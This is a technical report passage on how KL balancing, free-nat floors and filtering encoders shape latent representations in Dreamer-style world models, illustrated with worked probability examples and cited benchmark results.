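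*DiWA* (Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit in robotics. It trains robot policies inside a DreamerV2-type world model with a balancing coefficient of 0.8, and calls balancing crucial for sharp and consistent imagined sequences because it speeds up the prior's convergence towards the posterior. That explanation fits only if the 0.8 weights the term that trains the prior, but the printed formula attaches it to the term that restrains the encoder, which would have the opposite effect.

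### The two terms in DreamerV3

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the DreamerV3 paper, lists KL balancing and free bits together among its robustness techniques. It uses the same settings on every benchmark, from 2D games to robot control, with 1 free nat. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, which extends DreamerV3 to two-player games, give its KL weights as 1 and 0.1. Writing q for the encoder posterior q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) and p for the prior p(zₜ | hₜ), the two terms are

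```
dynamics term:          1.0 · max( 1, KL( sg(q) ‖ p ) )
representation term:    0.1 · max( 1, KL( q ‖ sg(p) ) )
```

The dynamics term trains the prior. For a categorical latent, the derivative of this KL with respect to the prior's score for a class is p − q, the prior's probability minus the posterior's. If the prior gives a class 0.25 and the encoder posterior gives it 1, the update raises the score in proportion to 0.75. Many different observations can follow the same memory h, and ignoring the floor, their updates cancel when p equals the average of their posteriors. A prior trained to that point generates each latent code as often as the encoder does, as imagination requires.

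The representation term restrains the encoder by pulling the posterior towards what the prior could have predicted, at a tenth of the weight. The encoder can therefore move far from the prior if that improves reconstruction even modestly.

The stop-gradient in the dynamics term blocks the gradient only to the same step's posterior. The network computes the prior's input, h, from latents that the encoder produced at earlier steps, so the gradient still reaches the encoder through those latents. Hafner and colleagues described this path in PlaNet, where the gradient passes through the prior into the previous step's posterior. In DreamerV3, the gradient along this path has weight 1. The objective therefore penalizes the encoder with weight 0.1 for recording information the prior did not predict, and rewards it with weight 1 if that information makes later latents easier to predict.

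DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical distribution. This keeps the probability of each class at or above 0.01 / 32, or about 0.0003, and limits the KL for one variable to about 8 nats. Without the mixture, the KL would be infinite if the prior gave zero probability to a class that the encoder gave a positive probability.

### Why the updates do not follow a bound

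If the prediction losses are true negative log-probabilities, the negative of DreamerV3's total loss is still a lower bound on log p(x), because 1.1 · max(1, KL) is never smaller than the KL. This bound is looser than the ELBO, and the training updates do not maximise it.

If there were no floor and the prior and encoder shared no parameters, the prior would converge to the average posterior, whatever the weight on its term. The encoder and decoder would converge to the point where reconstruction loss plus 0.1 times the KL is lowest. Training would therefore end where it would with a single KL weight of 0.1, and that objective is not a bound. In the museum example, the latent that copies the picture scored 0.020 nats at this weight, although no model can predict the pictures with an average loss below 0.199 nats. At the same weight, the museum's encoder gave a theft a probability of 0.0001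 instead of 0.053.

Nor do the updates follow the gradient of any other single function. A gradient has to pass a simple test: the effect of the encoder's parameters on the prior's update must equal the effect of the prior's parameters on the encoder's update, because both are the same mixed second derivative. Here they are

```
effect of encoder on the prior's update:    1.0 · ∂²KL / ∂(encoder) ∂(prior)
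effect of prior on the encoder's update:    0.1 · ∂²KL / ∂(encoder) ∂(prior)
```

and they differ by a factor of ten. In a real recurrent state-space model the prior and the encoder also share the memory network, which receives gradients at weight 1 through the prior and at weight 0.1 through the encoder. Describing DreamerV3 as a model with KL weight 0.1 is therefore a useful approximation for the encoder, and a poor one for the memory.

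### What the one-nat floor leaves uncorrected

The floor's effect depends on where the code applies it. *DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) applies it to both terms before averaging over time steps and sequences. The KL is summed over all the categorical variables of one step, and the larger of that sum and 1 nat goes into the average. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the guide to a widely used implementation, also lists free nats as part of the world-model loss.

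Suppose one fact is new at some step, the encoder posterior gives it probability 1, and nothing else in the latent departs from the prior. The KL is then −ln p, where p is the prior's probability for the fact. It equals exactly 1 nat when

```
p  =  1/e  =  0.368
```

When p is above about 37%, both terms are constant, so neither has a gradient. Even if the memory already contains enough to predict the fact with certainty, training may stop raising the prior probability once it reaches about 37%, and imagined sequences would then get the fact wrong up to 63% of the time.

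The museum shows a stranger effect. Take the latent that copies the picture, where an empty case appears on 5% of nights. A calibrated prior gives "empty" 0.05. With the floor applied night by night, the average cost is

```
prior 0.05 on "empty":   0.95 · max(1, 0.051) + 0.05 · max(1, 2.996)  =  1.100
prior 0.40 on "empty":   0.95 · max(1, 0.511) + 0.05 · max(1, 0.916)  =  1.000
```

The badly calibrated prior has the lower penalty. On ordinary nights the KL is below the floor, so only the rare nights train the prior, and they raise its probability of "empty" until it reaches 0.368. Every prior between 0.368 and 0.632 has the same minimal penalty, and a model trained this way would generate an empty case on at least 37% of imagined nights. If the code instead applied the floor to the average over all nights, the KL would not train the prior anywhere from almost zero up to about 0.64, because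 the average stays below 1 nat throughout that range. A prior at 0.05 would stay there, but the KL would not move other priors in the range towards it.

The floor also leaves some encoder errors unpenalized. In the three-valued museum latent, raising the probability of a faked feed to 0.5 without evidence gave a KL of 0.857 nats. A one-nat floor removes the penalty for this error, and the encoder could raise the probability to about 0.55 before the penalty begins. The objective now allows errors about the unseen fact in both the encoder's distribution and the prior, whereas the plain ELBO allowed them only in the prior.

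These are worst cases, because the floor applies to the KL of the whole latent. One fact that the prior put at 37% uses up the allowance, and so do 32 facts that it put at 97% each. If a busy corridor behind the diamond adds more than a nat every night, the KL is always above the floor and the prior's probability for "empty" trains normally, down to 0.05. The prior network also shares its weights across all situations, so what it learns on eventful steps can carry over to quiet ones. The distortion should be greatest where little happens apart from the rare event.

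In return, the floor protects against posterior collapse. Reducing the KL below one nat doesn't lower the penalty, so the penalty doesn't push the encoder to discard that remaining information. One nat is less than 1% of what the latent can hold, but it keeps some gradient from the decoder flowing through the latent while the prior is still poor.

### How one fact reaches the memory

An observation reaches the memory h only through the sampled latent z, so the KL term penalizes new information once, when it enters. Following a single fact shows the size of this penalty under DreamerV3's weights.

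A robot's camera films a hand putting a red block into one of four identical drawers and closing it. Beforehand, the prior gives each drawer a probability of 0.25. The encoder posterior then gives the second drawer a probability of 1, so if nothing else is new, the KL for that step is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. The first nat falls below the floor and isn't penalized. The representation term weights the remaining 0.386 nats by 0.1, so recording the block's location adds 0.039 to the encoder's loss.

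At the next step, the closed drawers look alike, so the new image doesn't show which one holds the block, but h can now contain "second drawer". If the new latent repeats this fact, the prior and posterior both give it probability 1, and the KL is ln 1 = 0. The latent doesn't have to repeat it, because the decoder reads h directly. No term in the loss penalizes storing the fact in h, so the model can keep it for as long as the memory network preserves it.

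Suppose the hand opens the second drawer 40 steps later. If h still contains the fact, the prior predicts the block, so seeing it adds nothing to the KL. If the memory has lost the fact, the KL at that step is 1.386 nats again, and this time the dynamics term counts it at full weight. Above the floor, the loss is 0.386 from the dynamics term plus 0.039 from the representation term, or about 0.42. Remembering the fact therefore avoids a loss roughly ten times the penalty for first encoding it. DreamerV3 trains on sequences of 64 steps, so a single update can train the model to remember a fact only if it matters again within that window. If nobody ever opens the drawer, keeping the fact doesn't change the loss.

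The sampled latent alone would store the fact unreliably. With the 1% uniform mixture, each redraw keeps the right class with probability 0.990 at best, so the probability that the fact survives 50 redraws with no image to correct mistakes is at most about 0.61. The deterministic memory avoids this loss.

However, the memory h receives only a sample from the encoder posterior, not its probabilities. If the hand had partly blocked the view, the posterior might have given 0.7 to the second drawer and 0.3 to the third. The sample picks one drawer, and h continues from that choice. It keeps the uncertainty only if other parts of z happen to encode it. PyTorch's library stores h under the name "belief", but no part of the loss requires h to contain these probabilities.

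### When the default weights lose information

DreamerV3 works across many benchmarks with one set of loss weights, but Holeček and Lisý found a setting where those weights fail. They begin with a constructed example in which a random draw picks one of 101 equally likely numbers between 0 and 1, and the number later affects one observation and the final reward. A model that records the number exactly has a KL of ln 101, or 4.62 nats. The two KL terms, weighted 1 and 0.1, then add 5.08 to the loss. In a collapsed model that ignores the number, prediction errors add at most 0.94. Holeček and Lisý conclude that collapse can be the best solution under DreamerV3's loss, though their proof leaves out the floor on the KL terms.

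The comparison adds the two terms, but the larger one sends no gradient to the encoder at that step. The table below recomputes the example with only the encoder's own weight of 0.1, which changes the sums. It also includes a loss that the proof omits. DreamerV3 represents a reward as a split between two neighbouring bins, so even a perfect prediction here has an average loss of about 0.50.

| What the latent records | Prediction loss | KL | Total, both terms (weight 1.1) | Total, encoder's term only (weight 0.1) |
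|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Whether the number is above one half | 0.58 | 0.69 | 1.34 | 0.65 |
| The exact number | 0.50 | 4.62 | 5.57 | 0.96 |

With the KL weight applied to the encoder, recording the draw exactly still gives a higher loss than not recording it. Recording it coarsely gives a lower loss than either, and a one-nat floor would remove the penalty on its 0.69 nats of KL. By this calculation, the encoder should keep only a coarse version of the draw.

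Something like that happened in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. Each of two players receives a private card, which makes 30 equally likely deals, and one of the four remaining cards later becomes public. A model that distinguishes every deal should have a KL of ln 30 = 3.40 nats at the deal, and ln 4 = 1.39 at the public card. Holeček and Lisý trained several versions with ten seeds each and a floor of 0.2 nats. Three of them used the same latent, two variables with six classes each:

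| Weights (dynamics, representation) | KL at the deal | KL at the public card | Share of the prior matching no possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.1, the default | about 1.5 | about 1.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 and 0.01 | 2.9 | about 1.45 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 and 0 | 3.45 | 2.4 | 0.63 |

With the default weights, the latent carried less than half the information in the deal. The decoder often spread its prediction over several cards, and the agent played worse than one trained without a world model. Dividing both weights by ten recovered most of the information, and the agent played nearly as well as a model-free agent that reuses stored games. Both weights changed together, so this comparison does not show which of them mattered.

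The last two rows differ only in the representation term. Without it, the latent distinguished every deal, but the encoder's codes kept drifting during training and the prior could not track them. The KL at the public card was 2.4 nats. A card drawn from four carries at most 1.39 nats, so about 1 nat must be mismatch between the prior and the encoder's codes. This version played worst late in training. A weight of only 0.01 on the representation term was enough to prevent most of the drift.

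Even the best version sometimes generated deals in which both players had the same card, which is impossible with a real deck. The prior samples its categorical variables independently given h, so if each variable encodes one player's card, the samples can repeat a card. A fact that depends on several variables together is therefore harder for the prior to represent than a fact held in one.

Holeček and Lisý argue that these failures do not contradict DreamerV3's record in Atari or Minecraft. Chance events in those games have few outcomes, resemble noise, or make little difference to good play. A card deal has many distinct outcomes that decide the game but look almost alike to a decoder.

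### Larger latents and real robots

Scaling up the latent has also required new KL weights. Kotb and colleagues built DreamFormer for CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows chains of up to five instructions in everyday language, such as opening a drawer. To encode full-resolution images from two cameras, they doubled the latent to 64 variables with 32 classes each, which raises its capacity to 222 nats. Early in training, the posterior concentrated on a single class per variable and left much of the new capacity unused. A variable carries no information if it gives the same class for every image. Certainty alone doesn't show that this has happened, because a good encoder can be certain of a different class for each image.

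Kotb and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the KL term, which now sums over twice as many variables and so constrains the encoder more at the same coefficient. They start with weights of 1.0 for the dynamics term and 0.1 for the representation term, and raise them to 2.0 and 0.5 over the first 250,000 training steps. The lower initial weights give the encoder more freedom while it learns to represent the images. The ratio between the weights falls from 10 to 1, as in DreamerV3, to 4 to 1, as in DreamerV2.

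They also reward the posterior for spreading its probability. The bonus is 10 times the entropy divided by its maximum of 222 nats, or about 0.045 per nat. This is smaller than the entropy reward already in the KL, which is worth 0.1 per nat at the start. But the floor switches off the KL's reward when the KL drops below 1 nat, as happens when the latent collapses, while the separate bonus still applies.

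In an ablation, Kotb and colleagues went back to the 32 × 32 latent with DreamerV2's standard objective. The average number of instructions completed in a row fell from 2.44 to 2.02, and the share of five-instruction chains completed fell from 22.7% to 14.0%. Replacing the image encoder with a simpler one lowered the average only to 2.32. The first ablation removed the larger latent, the entropy bonus and the weight schedule together, so the 0.42 drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

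DreamFormer also gives its encoder only the current image and its decoder only z. In the drawer example, the memory could still predict what the drawer contains, but the encoder could not use that prediction to interpret a blurred image. Suppose the memory makes the block 99% likely and the blurred image alone leaves it at 50%. The KL is then 1.61 nats because the encoder is less certain than the prior. An encoder that reads h, as in Dreamer, could keep the 99% estimate.

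Chandra and colleagues trained one world model on six hours of simulated play and another on four hours of recordings from a real robot arm. The settings were identical except for the overall KL weight, which was 0.3 in simulation and 1.0 on the real robot. If the balancing works as their text describes, the weight restraining the encoder was 0.06 in simulation and 0.2 in reality. A heavier penalty makes sense for real cameras, because their images contain noise that takes many bits to encode and is useless for control. But by the same arithmetic as with PlaNet's flickering pixel, it also means a real detail must be larger before the encoder records it.

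## An encoder that sees only the past: the cost of guessing hidden facts

Dreamer's encoder uses only the memory and the current image (filtering). The exact posterior over a sequence also uses later evidence (smoothing). A later image can reveal more about the present moment than the current one does. For example, if someone opens the museum's case in the morning, what they find shows whether the camera's images were accurate overnight.

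Hafner and colleagues chose a filtering encoder for PlaNet because a planning agent has to act without seeing future observations. They noted that a model could still use smoothing during training. The Dreamer agents kept the filtering encoder, and the survey *World Models* (2026) describes its output as the agent's belief about the current state, which enables "principled uncertainty-aware planning". But training does not, in general, drive the encoder to the correct belief given the past. One more step in the diamond example shows why.

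### An inspection the next morning

The thief and the camera are as before, with equal weights on reconstruction and KL. In the morning an inspector examines the case and reports "safe" or "stolen", and the report is correct with probability 0.99 whether or not the diamond was stolen. On nights when the picture shows the diamond, the probability of theft is still 1 in 19, or 5.3%, so the inspector reports "stolen" on (1/19) × 0.99 + (18/19) × 0.01 ≈ 6.16% of the following mornings.

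Suppose first that the latent copies the picture. The memory then contains the fact that the camera showed a diamond, and a network can compute the 5.3% from that. The cost for the two steps, averaged over mornings, is

```
picture:      ln(1 / 0.95)                                        =  0.0513
inspection:   0.0616 · ln(1 / 0.0616) + 0.9384 · ln(1 / 0.9384)   =  0.2313

total                                                             =  0.283
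```

No model can do better on average, because these are the true frequencies.

Now suppose the latent has to state whether the diamond is gone, and the memory receives only a sample of that statement. After a sample of "safe", the decoder gives the report "stolen" a probability of 0.01. After a sample of "stolen", it gives it 0.99. The average cost of the morning's report is then

```
after "safe":     0.0616 · ln(1 / 0.01) + 0.9384 · ln(1 / 0.99)   =  0.293
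after "stolen":   0.0616 · ln(1 / 0.99) + 0.9384 · ln(1 / 0.01)   =  4.322
```

An encoder that puts the correct 5.3% on theft draws "stolen" on one night in 19. Those draws are independent of which nights had a thief, so 18 of every 19 are wrong, and each wrong one adds a lot to the loss. The total loss is 0.556 nats, almost twice the minimum.

The encoder can lower this cost by reporting something other than the correct belief. The best it can do is to multiply each prior-times-decoder weight by a factor for the expected future cost:

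```
q("stolen")  ∝  0.05 · e^(−4.322)  =  0.0007
q("safe")    ∝  0.90 · e^(−0.293)  =  0.6714
```

After normalisation, the probability of theft is about 0.1%, and the model's total loss is 0.397. An encoder that also has the inspector's report gives theft a probability of 84.6% after "stolen" and 0.06% after "safe". These are the exact posterior probabilities, so the gap closes and the loss returns to 0.283.

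| What the memory receives | Encoder's probability of theft | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The picture, from which the probability follows | none stated | 0.283 |
| A sample from the correct belief | 5.3% | 0.556 |
| A sample from the best filtering encoder | 0.1% | 0.397 |
| A sample from an encoder that has the report too | 84.6% or 0.06% | 0.283 |

In the one-step example, the plain ELBO did not reward the encoder for misstating its probabilities. Here the encoder understates the risk of theft by a factor of about fifty. The error grows as the future becomes more informative. With an inspector who is right 90% of the time, the best filtering encoder gives theft a probability of 1.1%, and this returns to 5.3% if the inspector guesses at random. The error always favours the likelier answer, and if the correct belief were exactly one half, the encoder would give one half.

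So a model's loss is higher if its sampled latent has to include a guess about a fact that the current observation leaves open. An encoder that must guess minimizes its loss by being overconfident, giving the likelier answer more probability than the evidence supports. Without the inspector's report, the option in the table with the lowest loss is to make no guess and keep the evidence in memory, which preserves the probability. A recurrent state-space model can do this, but *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) also notes that its memory h receives observations only through z. So h can hold everything needed to work out the risk if z records what the camera showed, but the probability is lost if z records a guess about the thief instead.

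The distortion arises only if the inspection occurs in the training data, soon enough after the picture for one training sequence to contain both. If nothing later depends on the theft, the future losses are equal and the distortion disappears. The numbers are for a KL term at full weight with no floor. In this example, only the KL term penalizes moving all the way to "safe", so DreamerV3's lighter weight and one free nat would make the encoder even more overconfident.

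### Averages and products of posteriors

Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, derive the general rule. An encoder that lacks the future has to give one answer for all the futures that might follow. Compare the correct belief with the answer that the ELBO favours:

```
correct belief:          q(z)  =        E[ p(z | past, future) ]
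best filtering encoder:  q(z)  ∝  exp(  E[ log p(z | past, future) ]  )
```

The correct belief is the ordinary average of the smoothing posteriors over the possible futures given the past. The best encoder is their geometric average over the same futures, rescaled to sum to 1. A geometric average falls close to zero if some of its terms do. In the museum, the smoothing probability of theft is 84.6% on about 6% of mornings and 0.06% on the rest. The ordinary average is 5.3% and the rescaled geometric average is 0.1%, which matches the direct calculation.

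They call the resulting loss the *conditioning gap*. In the museum example, it is about 0.11 nats. A larger network or a more flexible family of distributions would not reduce it, because the formula already describes the best possible encoder for those inputs.

Their smallest example shows how this affects the rest of the model. The data x are Gaussian with variance 1. The model draws a latent z with variance 1, multiplies it by a number a, and adds noise with variance 0.1. An encoder with no input should output the prior. But when a² = 0.9, which reproduces the data distribution exactly, the best encoder instead has variance 0.1, as narrow as if it had been given x. (Bayer and colleagues print an even smaller variance, but their formula treats the 0.1 as a standard deviation.) They find that if training can also adjust a, it moves a away from the correct value. Working through the example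 shows that the ELBO is highest at a = 0. The latent then has no effect on the data, and the model predicts a variance of 0.1 when the true variance is 1.

Bayer and colleagues list PlaNet among the models whose encoders leave out later observations. To explain why it still works so well, they point to two cases in which the gap vanishes because later observations add nothing. In one, the dynamics are deterministic, so the previous state already determines the next one. In the other, each observation reveals the state. They suspect that the usual benchmarks, including simulated robot control, overrepresent these cases.

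They therefore tested data where neither applies. One model received images of handwritten digits one row at a time, so the first few rows could still belong to a 3, an 8, a 9 or a 0. Its bound was −88.5 nats per image with a smoothing encoder and −99.0 with a filtering encoder. With the filtering encoder, the digits it generated were also much less evenly spread over the ten classes. On traffic speeds near Seattle, where jams appear suddenly, the filtering model's forecasts were too narrow. Letting the encoder look at seven time steps before inferring the first state removed most of that disadvantage and raised the test bound from −2.97 to −2.75, compared with −2.78 for full smoothing.

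### Hamsters that turn into cats

The museum calculation held the dynamics fixed, so a stolen diamond was already gone when the camera took its picture. Training adjusts the dynamics too, and it can reach a low cost by moving some thefts to after the picture. Suppose the prior probability of an overnight theft is 5%, every such theft shows an empty case, and thieves take 1 in 19 of the remaining diamonds between the picture and the inspection. This model gives every combination of picture and report its true frequency. The picture now fully determines the first latent, so a filtering encoder is exact and the cost is 0.283.

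The false story therefore scores about 0.11 nats better than the true one whenever the latent has to encode the diamond's location. In the false story, the camera feed is always accurate, so there is no faked feed to represent. This story only ties with a model that keeps the probability in memory, so the objective doesn't force a model to learn it, but learning it is one way to predict well without representing the deception.

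Becker and Neumann make the same argument about recurrent state-space models, using an example. A stranger holding a box says there is a hamster inside, but when the box opens, a cat jumps out. Someone who can revise their beliefs about the past concludes that the stranger lied. Someone who can't still believes the box held a hamster at the first step and a cat at the second, and so learns that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. The filtering encoder can't revise its earlier estimates either, so the transition model has to account for every surprise and overestimates how random the world is.

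They checked this on a system simple enough to solve exactly, a damped oscillation in four dimensions with Gaussian noise. The models received the true observation model and learned only the dynamics, from 1,000 sequences of 50 steps. Training with smoothing recovered the true transition variance of 0.01. Training with the RSSM's objective produced a much larger variance, and its estimate of how the state moves was about ten times further from the truth. The RSSM's encoder also gave the true states a lower probability than the correct filter did, so it was a poor filter as well as a poor smoother. Replacing the exact smoother with a neural network made no difference, which suggests that the objective was the cause.

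The overconfidence of Bayer and colleagues' encoder is consistent with the excess noise in Becker and Neumann's dynamics. When an encoder is too certain of one version of the past, later observations often contradict it, and the transition model has to account for the resulting changes as noise.

### When the wrong noise level helps

Becker and Neumann tested whether a smoothing encoder would improve the first Dreamer agent on eight simulated control tasks. They added a small network that runs backwards over the images during training and passes a summary of the future to the encoder. They also tried approximating uncertainty due to limited data with *Monte Carlo dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that repeated predictions differ.

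The third row of the table below is the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN), their own replacement for the RSSM. A Kalman filter applies Bayes' rule exactly to linear systems with Gaussian noise. The VRKN's encoder turns each image into a point in latent space and a noise level. If something blocks the view, the noise level should be high, and the Kalman update then relies mostly on the prior. During training, standard smoothing equations carry information from later images back to earlier states, with no extra parameters to learn. When the agent acts, it uses only the filter. The VRKN has no separate deterministic memory. Each score in the table is the unweighted average of the final results on each task, out of a possible 1,000.

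| Model | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| RSSM | 695 | 692 |
| RSSM with a smoothing encoder | 578 | 603 |
| VRKN | 524 | 715 |

Smoothing made the ordinary RSSM worse. Becker and Neumann suggest that this is because the exaggerated noise was useful. The model is trained to make observations likely, while the agent is scored on reward, and an exploring agent keeps reaching states that the model has never met. A model with exaggerated noise is less likely to make confident but wrong predictions there. Without that noise, something else has to prevent overconfidence. Dropout seems to do this in the VRKN, where removing it lowers the score by almost 200 points. Dropout hardly helps in the smoothing RSSM, which they attribute to the extra backward network. That part of the explanation is a conjecture, since they didn't test other ways to build the backward pass.

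The simulators behind those eight tasks are almost deterministic. Becker and Neumann then changed four tasks so that getting the uncertainty right would matter. In some versions, discs or walls drift across the image. In others, the agent receives an image only every four to eight steps, and some of these also give it joint positions at every step. Some versions also add random noise to the actions.

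| Change to the task | RSSM | VRKN |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting discs | 510 | 557 |
| Sliding walls | 685 | 752 |
| Missing images | 397 | 543 |
| Missing images, noisy actions | 295 | 497 |
| Missing images plus joint positions | 637 | 738 |
| Missing images plus joint positions, noisy actions | 487 | 653 |

The VRKN scored higher in 23 of the 24 individual comparisons. The largest difference was in a task where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. With missing images and noisy actions, the VRKN scored 633 and the RSSM 203. By this argument, the RSSM should have the most trouble in this setting, because the state drifts for several steps without an image, and when one arrives, the RSSM has to attribute the whole discrepancy to the last transition.

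In one sequence from that task, neither the ball nor the cup is visible at the start. While both are hidden, the VRKN's reconstructions hardly change, but the RSSM's show movement for which the images so far contain no evidence. One would expect such movement when each step is sampled from dynamics that are too noisy.

The VRKN differs from the RSSM in its linear dynamics, explicit noise levels and dropout as well as in smoothing, so the gains can't be attributed to smoothing alone. Both models used Gaussian latents and PlaNet's three free nats, so the same numbers may not hold for DreamerV3, though its encoder also can't use future observations.

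### High bounds with the wrong dynamics

Access to the future doesn't guarantee the right dynamics either. In *Latent Matters*, Klushyn, Kurle and colleagues (2021) trained several models with smoothing encoders on short films of a swinging pendulum, each made of 15 tiny images. They then used linear regression to test how well the latent z predicted the pendulum's true angle and angular velocity. An R² of 1 means the latent predicts the quantity perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help at all. The models included a deep Kalman smoother, which is an earlier kind of neural state-space model, and their own extended Kalman VAE, which uses Kalman equations somewhat as the VRKN does.

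| Model and training | Test ELBO | R² for velocity | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Kalman smoother, KL weight rising to 1 | 804.0 | 0.040 | 0.0212 |
| Deep Kalman smoother, constrained | 804.1 | 0.962 | 0.0024 |
| Extended Kalman VAE, KL weight rising to 1 | 804.2 | 0.339 | 0.0019 |
| Extended Kalman VAE, constrained, learned initial prior | 807.3 | 0.998 | 0.0002 |

The first two rows have practically the same ELBO, but one latent contains almost nothing about the velocity while the other contains nearly all of it, and their prediction errors differ by a factor of nine. The cause is the same tie as in the one-step museum, which makes it easy for a latent to leave out a velocity that no single image shows.

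The "constrained" training removes some of the freedom by setting a target for the reconstruction error and minimising the KL subject to meeting it. A multiplier adjusts the balance automatically. In the example Klushyn and colleagues plot, the latent first encodes the angle, because a single image shows it. Once reconstruction is good enough, training shifts to the dynamics, and the latent starts to encode the velocity. The method in the last row also replaces the usual Gaussian prior over the first state with a learned one, so that sequences generated from scratch start in states the transition model encountered in training.

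Their result for the RSSM bears more directly on Dreamer. Even with constrained training, the R² for velocity in its z was only 0.086, yet the model predicted well from the fifth step, when its memory had received five images, with an error of 0.0005. When it started from the first step, with a z informed by all five images but a memory that had received only one, the error was 0.0031. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that the velocity is stored in the recurrent memory. That works well for prediction, although it limits how much smoothing over z can achieve. Someone who examined only z would wrongly report that the model ignores velocity.

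*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats memory in general as an approximation to the belief over hidden states, limited by capacity and data. For the RSSM, this seems more accurate than calling z the belief. However, a low R² in z combined with good predictions shows only that the memory carries the information needed for prediction, not that it holds calibrated probabilities.

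### Keeping more than one hypothesis

If a single sample loses the probability, one remedy is to store the probability separately. In *Temporal Difference Variational Auto-Encoder*, Gregor, Papamakarios and colleagues (2018) observe that ordinary training lets some of the uncertainty about the present "leak" into the previous sample. Recovering the full belief about the present would then require resampling every earlier latent, back to the start. Their model instead uses a recurrent network to compute a deterministic code b directly from the observations. The belief distribution over z is a function of b, with no samples in between.

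The training objective includes a KL from a smoothing distribution over the earlier latent to the belief at that earlier time:

```
KL( q(z₁ | z₂, b₁, b₂)  ‖  p(z₁ | b₁) )
```

Here the belief is on the right of the KL term, where the prior usually goes, so like Dreamer's prior it minimizes the term by matching the ordinary average of the distributions on the left. In the museum, the distribution on the left gives theft a probability of 84.6% on 6% of mornings and 0.06% on the rest, so this term trains the belief towards 5.3%. The future still affects the belief through training, but the agent can later compute the belief without it.

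*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) offers another remedy, replacing the single imagined state with several samples, called *particles*, each with its own memory and latent. One particle can follow a path to the left while another goes right. A single Gaussian would have to cover both paths and may put its peak between them, where no path exists. For the diamond, 19 particles with one marked "stolen" would represent the belief exactly, while two unweighted particles could represent only a 0, 50 or 100% chance of theft.

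Wong tested the idea in a game where an agent evades three predators that switch at random between chasing and intercepting. The base model was DreamerV3 with Gaussian latents instead of categorical ones. Scores are averaged over five seeds and are negative, with 0 as perfect play.

| Imagination | Particles | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary version | 1 | −9.21 | 0.80 |
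| Particles | 2 | −8.79 | 0.68 |
| Particles | 4 | −9.43 | 1.57 |
| Particles, several actions each, pruned | 2 | −53.78 | 12.14 |
| Particles, pruned | 8 | −26.84 | 23.03 |

Two particles gave a 4.5% better score and 28% lower variance. Wong also noticed that the ordinary agent tended to freeze briefly when a predator changed strategy, and the two-particle agent didn't. But the difference in score is smaller than the spread between seeds, so this is weak evidence. The pruned versions, which kept the branches with the highest predicted value, failed badly. Wong thinks they kept the unrealistically optimistic branches because there was no real observation to correct the value estimates.

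The game also has no hidden facts, since the agent can see every position, so the uncertainty is about what the predators will do next. Wong uses particles only in imagination, and the encoder still passes one sample to the memory at each real step. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether particles would help a model keep track of a fact that is already settled but unseen, such as a theft.

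### Facts that depend on each other

The RSSM's posterior is also *factorised*, meaning that it treats the parts of the latent as independent given the memory and the image. This limit applies even to an encoder with access to the whole future. In the Gaussian version, as *Biased Dreams* (2026) notes, all the distributions have a diagonal covariance, so their dimensions are uncorrelated. The encoder in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* likewise draws each categorical variable independently.

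In the example of the robot and the red block, suppose the camera's view leaves two drawers equally likely and the latent has a separate yes-or-no variable for each. The exact posterior gives 49.5% to "second drawer only" and 49.5% to "third drawer only", with 0.5% each for "both" and "neither" to allow for mistakes. A factorised encoder can either give each drawer its correct 50% probability, which puts half of the total probability on "both" and "neither", or pick one drawer.

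```
50% for each drawer:            KL to exact posterior  =  1.61
certain of the second drawer:   KL to exact posterior  =  0.70
```

Picking a drawer gives a much lower penalty, even though the encoder has no reason to prefer either one. The encoder is again overconfident, but for a different reason, and letting it see the future doesn't fix this unless the future shows which drawer is correct.

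A Gaussian latent has a milder version of this problem. If two dimensions each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the best independent approximation gives each a variance of 0.19, so the encoder's variance for each dimension is less than a fifth of the true variance.

The prior is factorised too, but it errs in the opposite direction from the encoder because it is on the other side of the KL. The KL heavily penalises the encoder, on the left, for putting probability where the exact posterior has almost none, so the encoder narrows. The prior, on the right, spreads because it is heavily penalised for missing anything the encoder produces, as when the poker model dealt both players the same card.

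How much this matters depends on how the model divides facts among its variables. A single categorical variable with one value per drawer can represent the 50–50 split exactly. Training somewhat favors such an arrangement, because the ELBO rises when the exact posterior becomes easier to match. A Gaussian latent can likewise learn axes along which the uncertainties are independent. But with 32 variables of 32 classes each, no single variable can have a value for every combination of facts, so some dependent facts will probably end up in separate variables. The individual probabilities for those facts can then be wrong even when the model predicts well.

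## Distracting backgrounds: using the penalty to discard information

Some information is better left out of the latent, although this report has so far mostly treated missing information as a fault. A robot working in front of a television, for example, does not need to represent what is on the screen. Several benchmarks recreate this situation by replacing the plain background of simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, with natural video. The video fills much of the image, changes constantly and has no effect on the task. Agents that do well with a plain background often fail with the video, so some researchers have tried using the KL penalty to filter it out.

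### Why a pixel decoder favours the video

A KL penalty alone doesn't keep the background video out of the latent state, because the pixel reconstruction loss weights everything by area. With PlaNet's settings, one nat of KL adds as much to the loss as 2 units of squared error. Suppose the video fills 3,000 of the 4,096 pixels, and each frame is at random either 0.1 brighter or 0.1 darker than average in all three color channels. Without that information, the decoder's squared error is 3,000 × 3 × 0.01 = 90, which adds 45 nats to the loss. Encoding the brightness adds only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of KL.

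Suppose the robot has to touch a target that covers 10 pixels, differs from the floor by 0.5 in each colour, and can be in any of 100 places. Leaving the target out of the reconstruction adds about 3.7 nats to the loss, while recording its place adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If the model is trained on pixels alone, the loss is therefore lower when it records the flicker and drops the target. Raising the KL weight doesn't help, because the weight would have to exceed 65 before omitting the flicker gave a lower loss than recording it. With DreamerV3's lower weight of 0.1, the model records the target, but also much more of the video.

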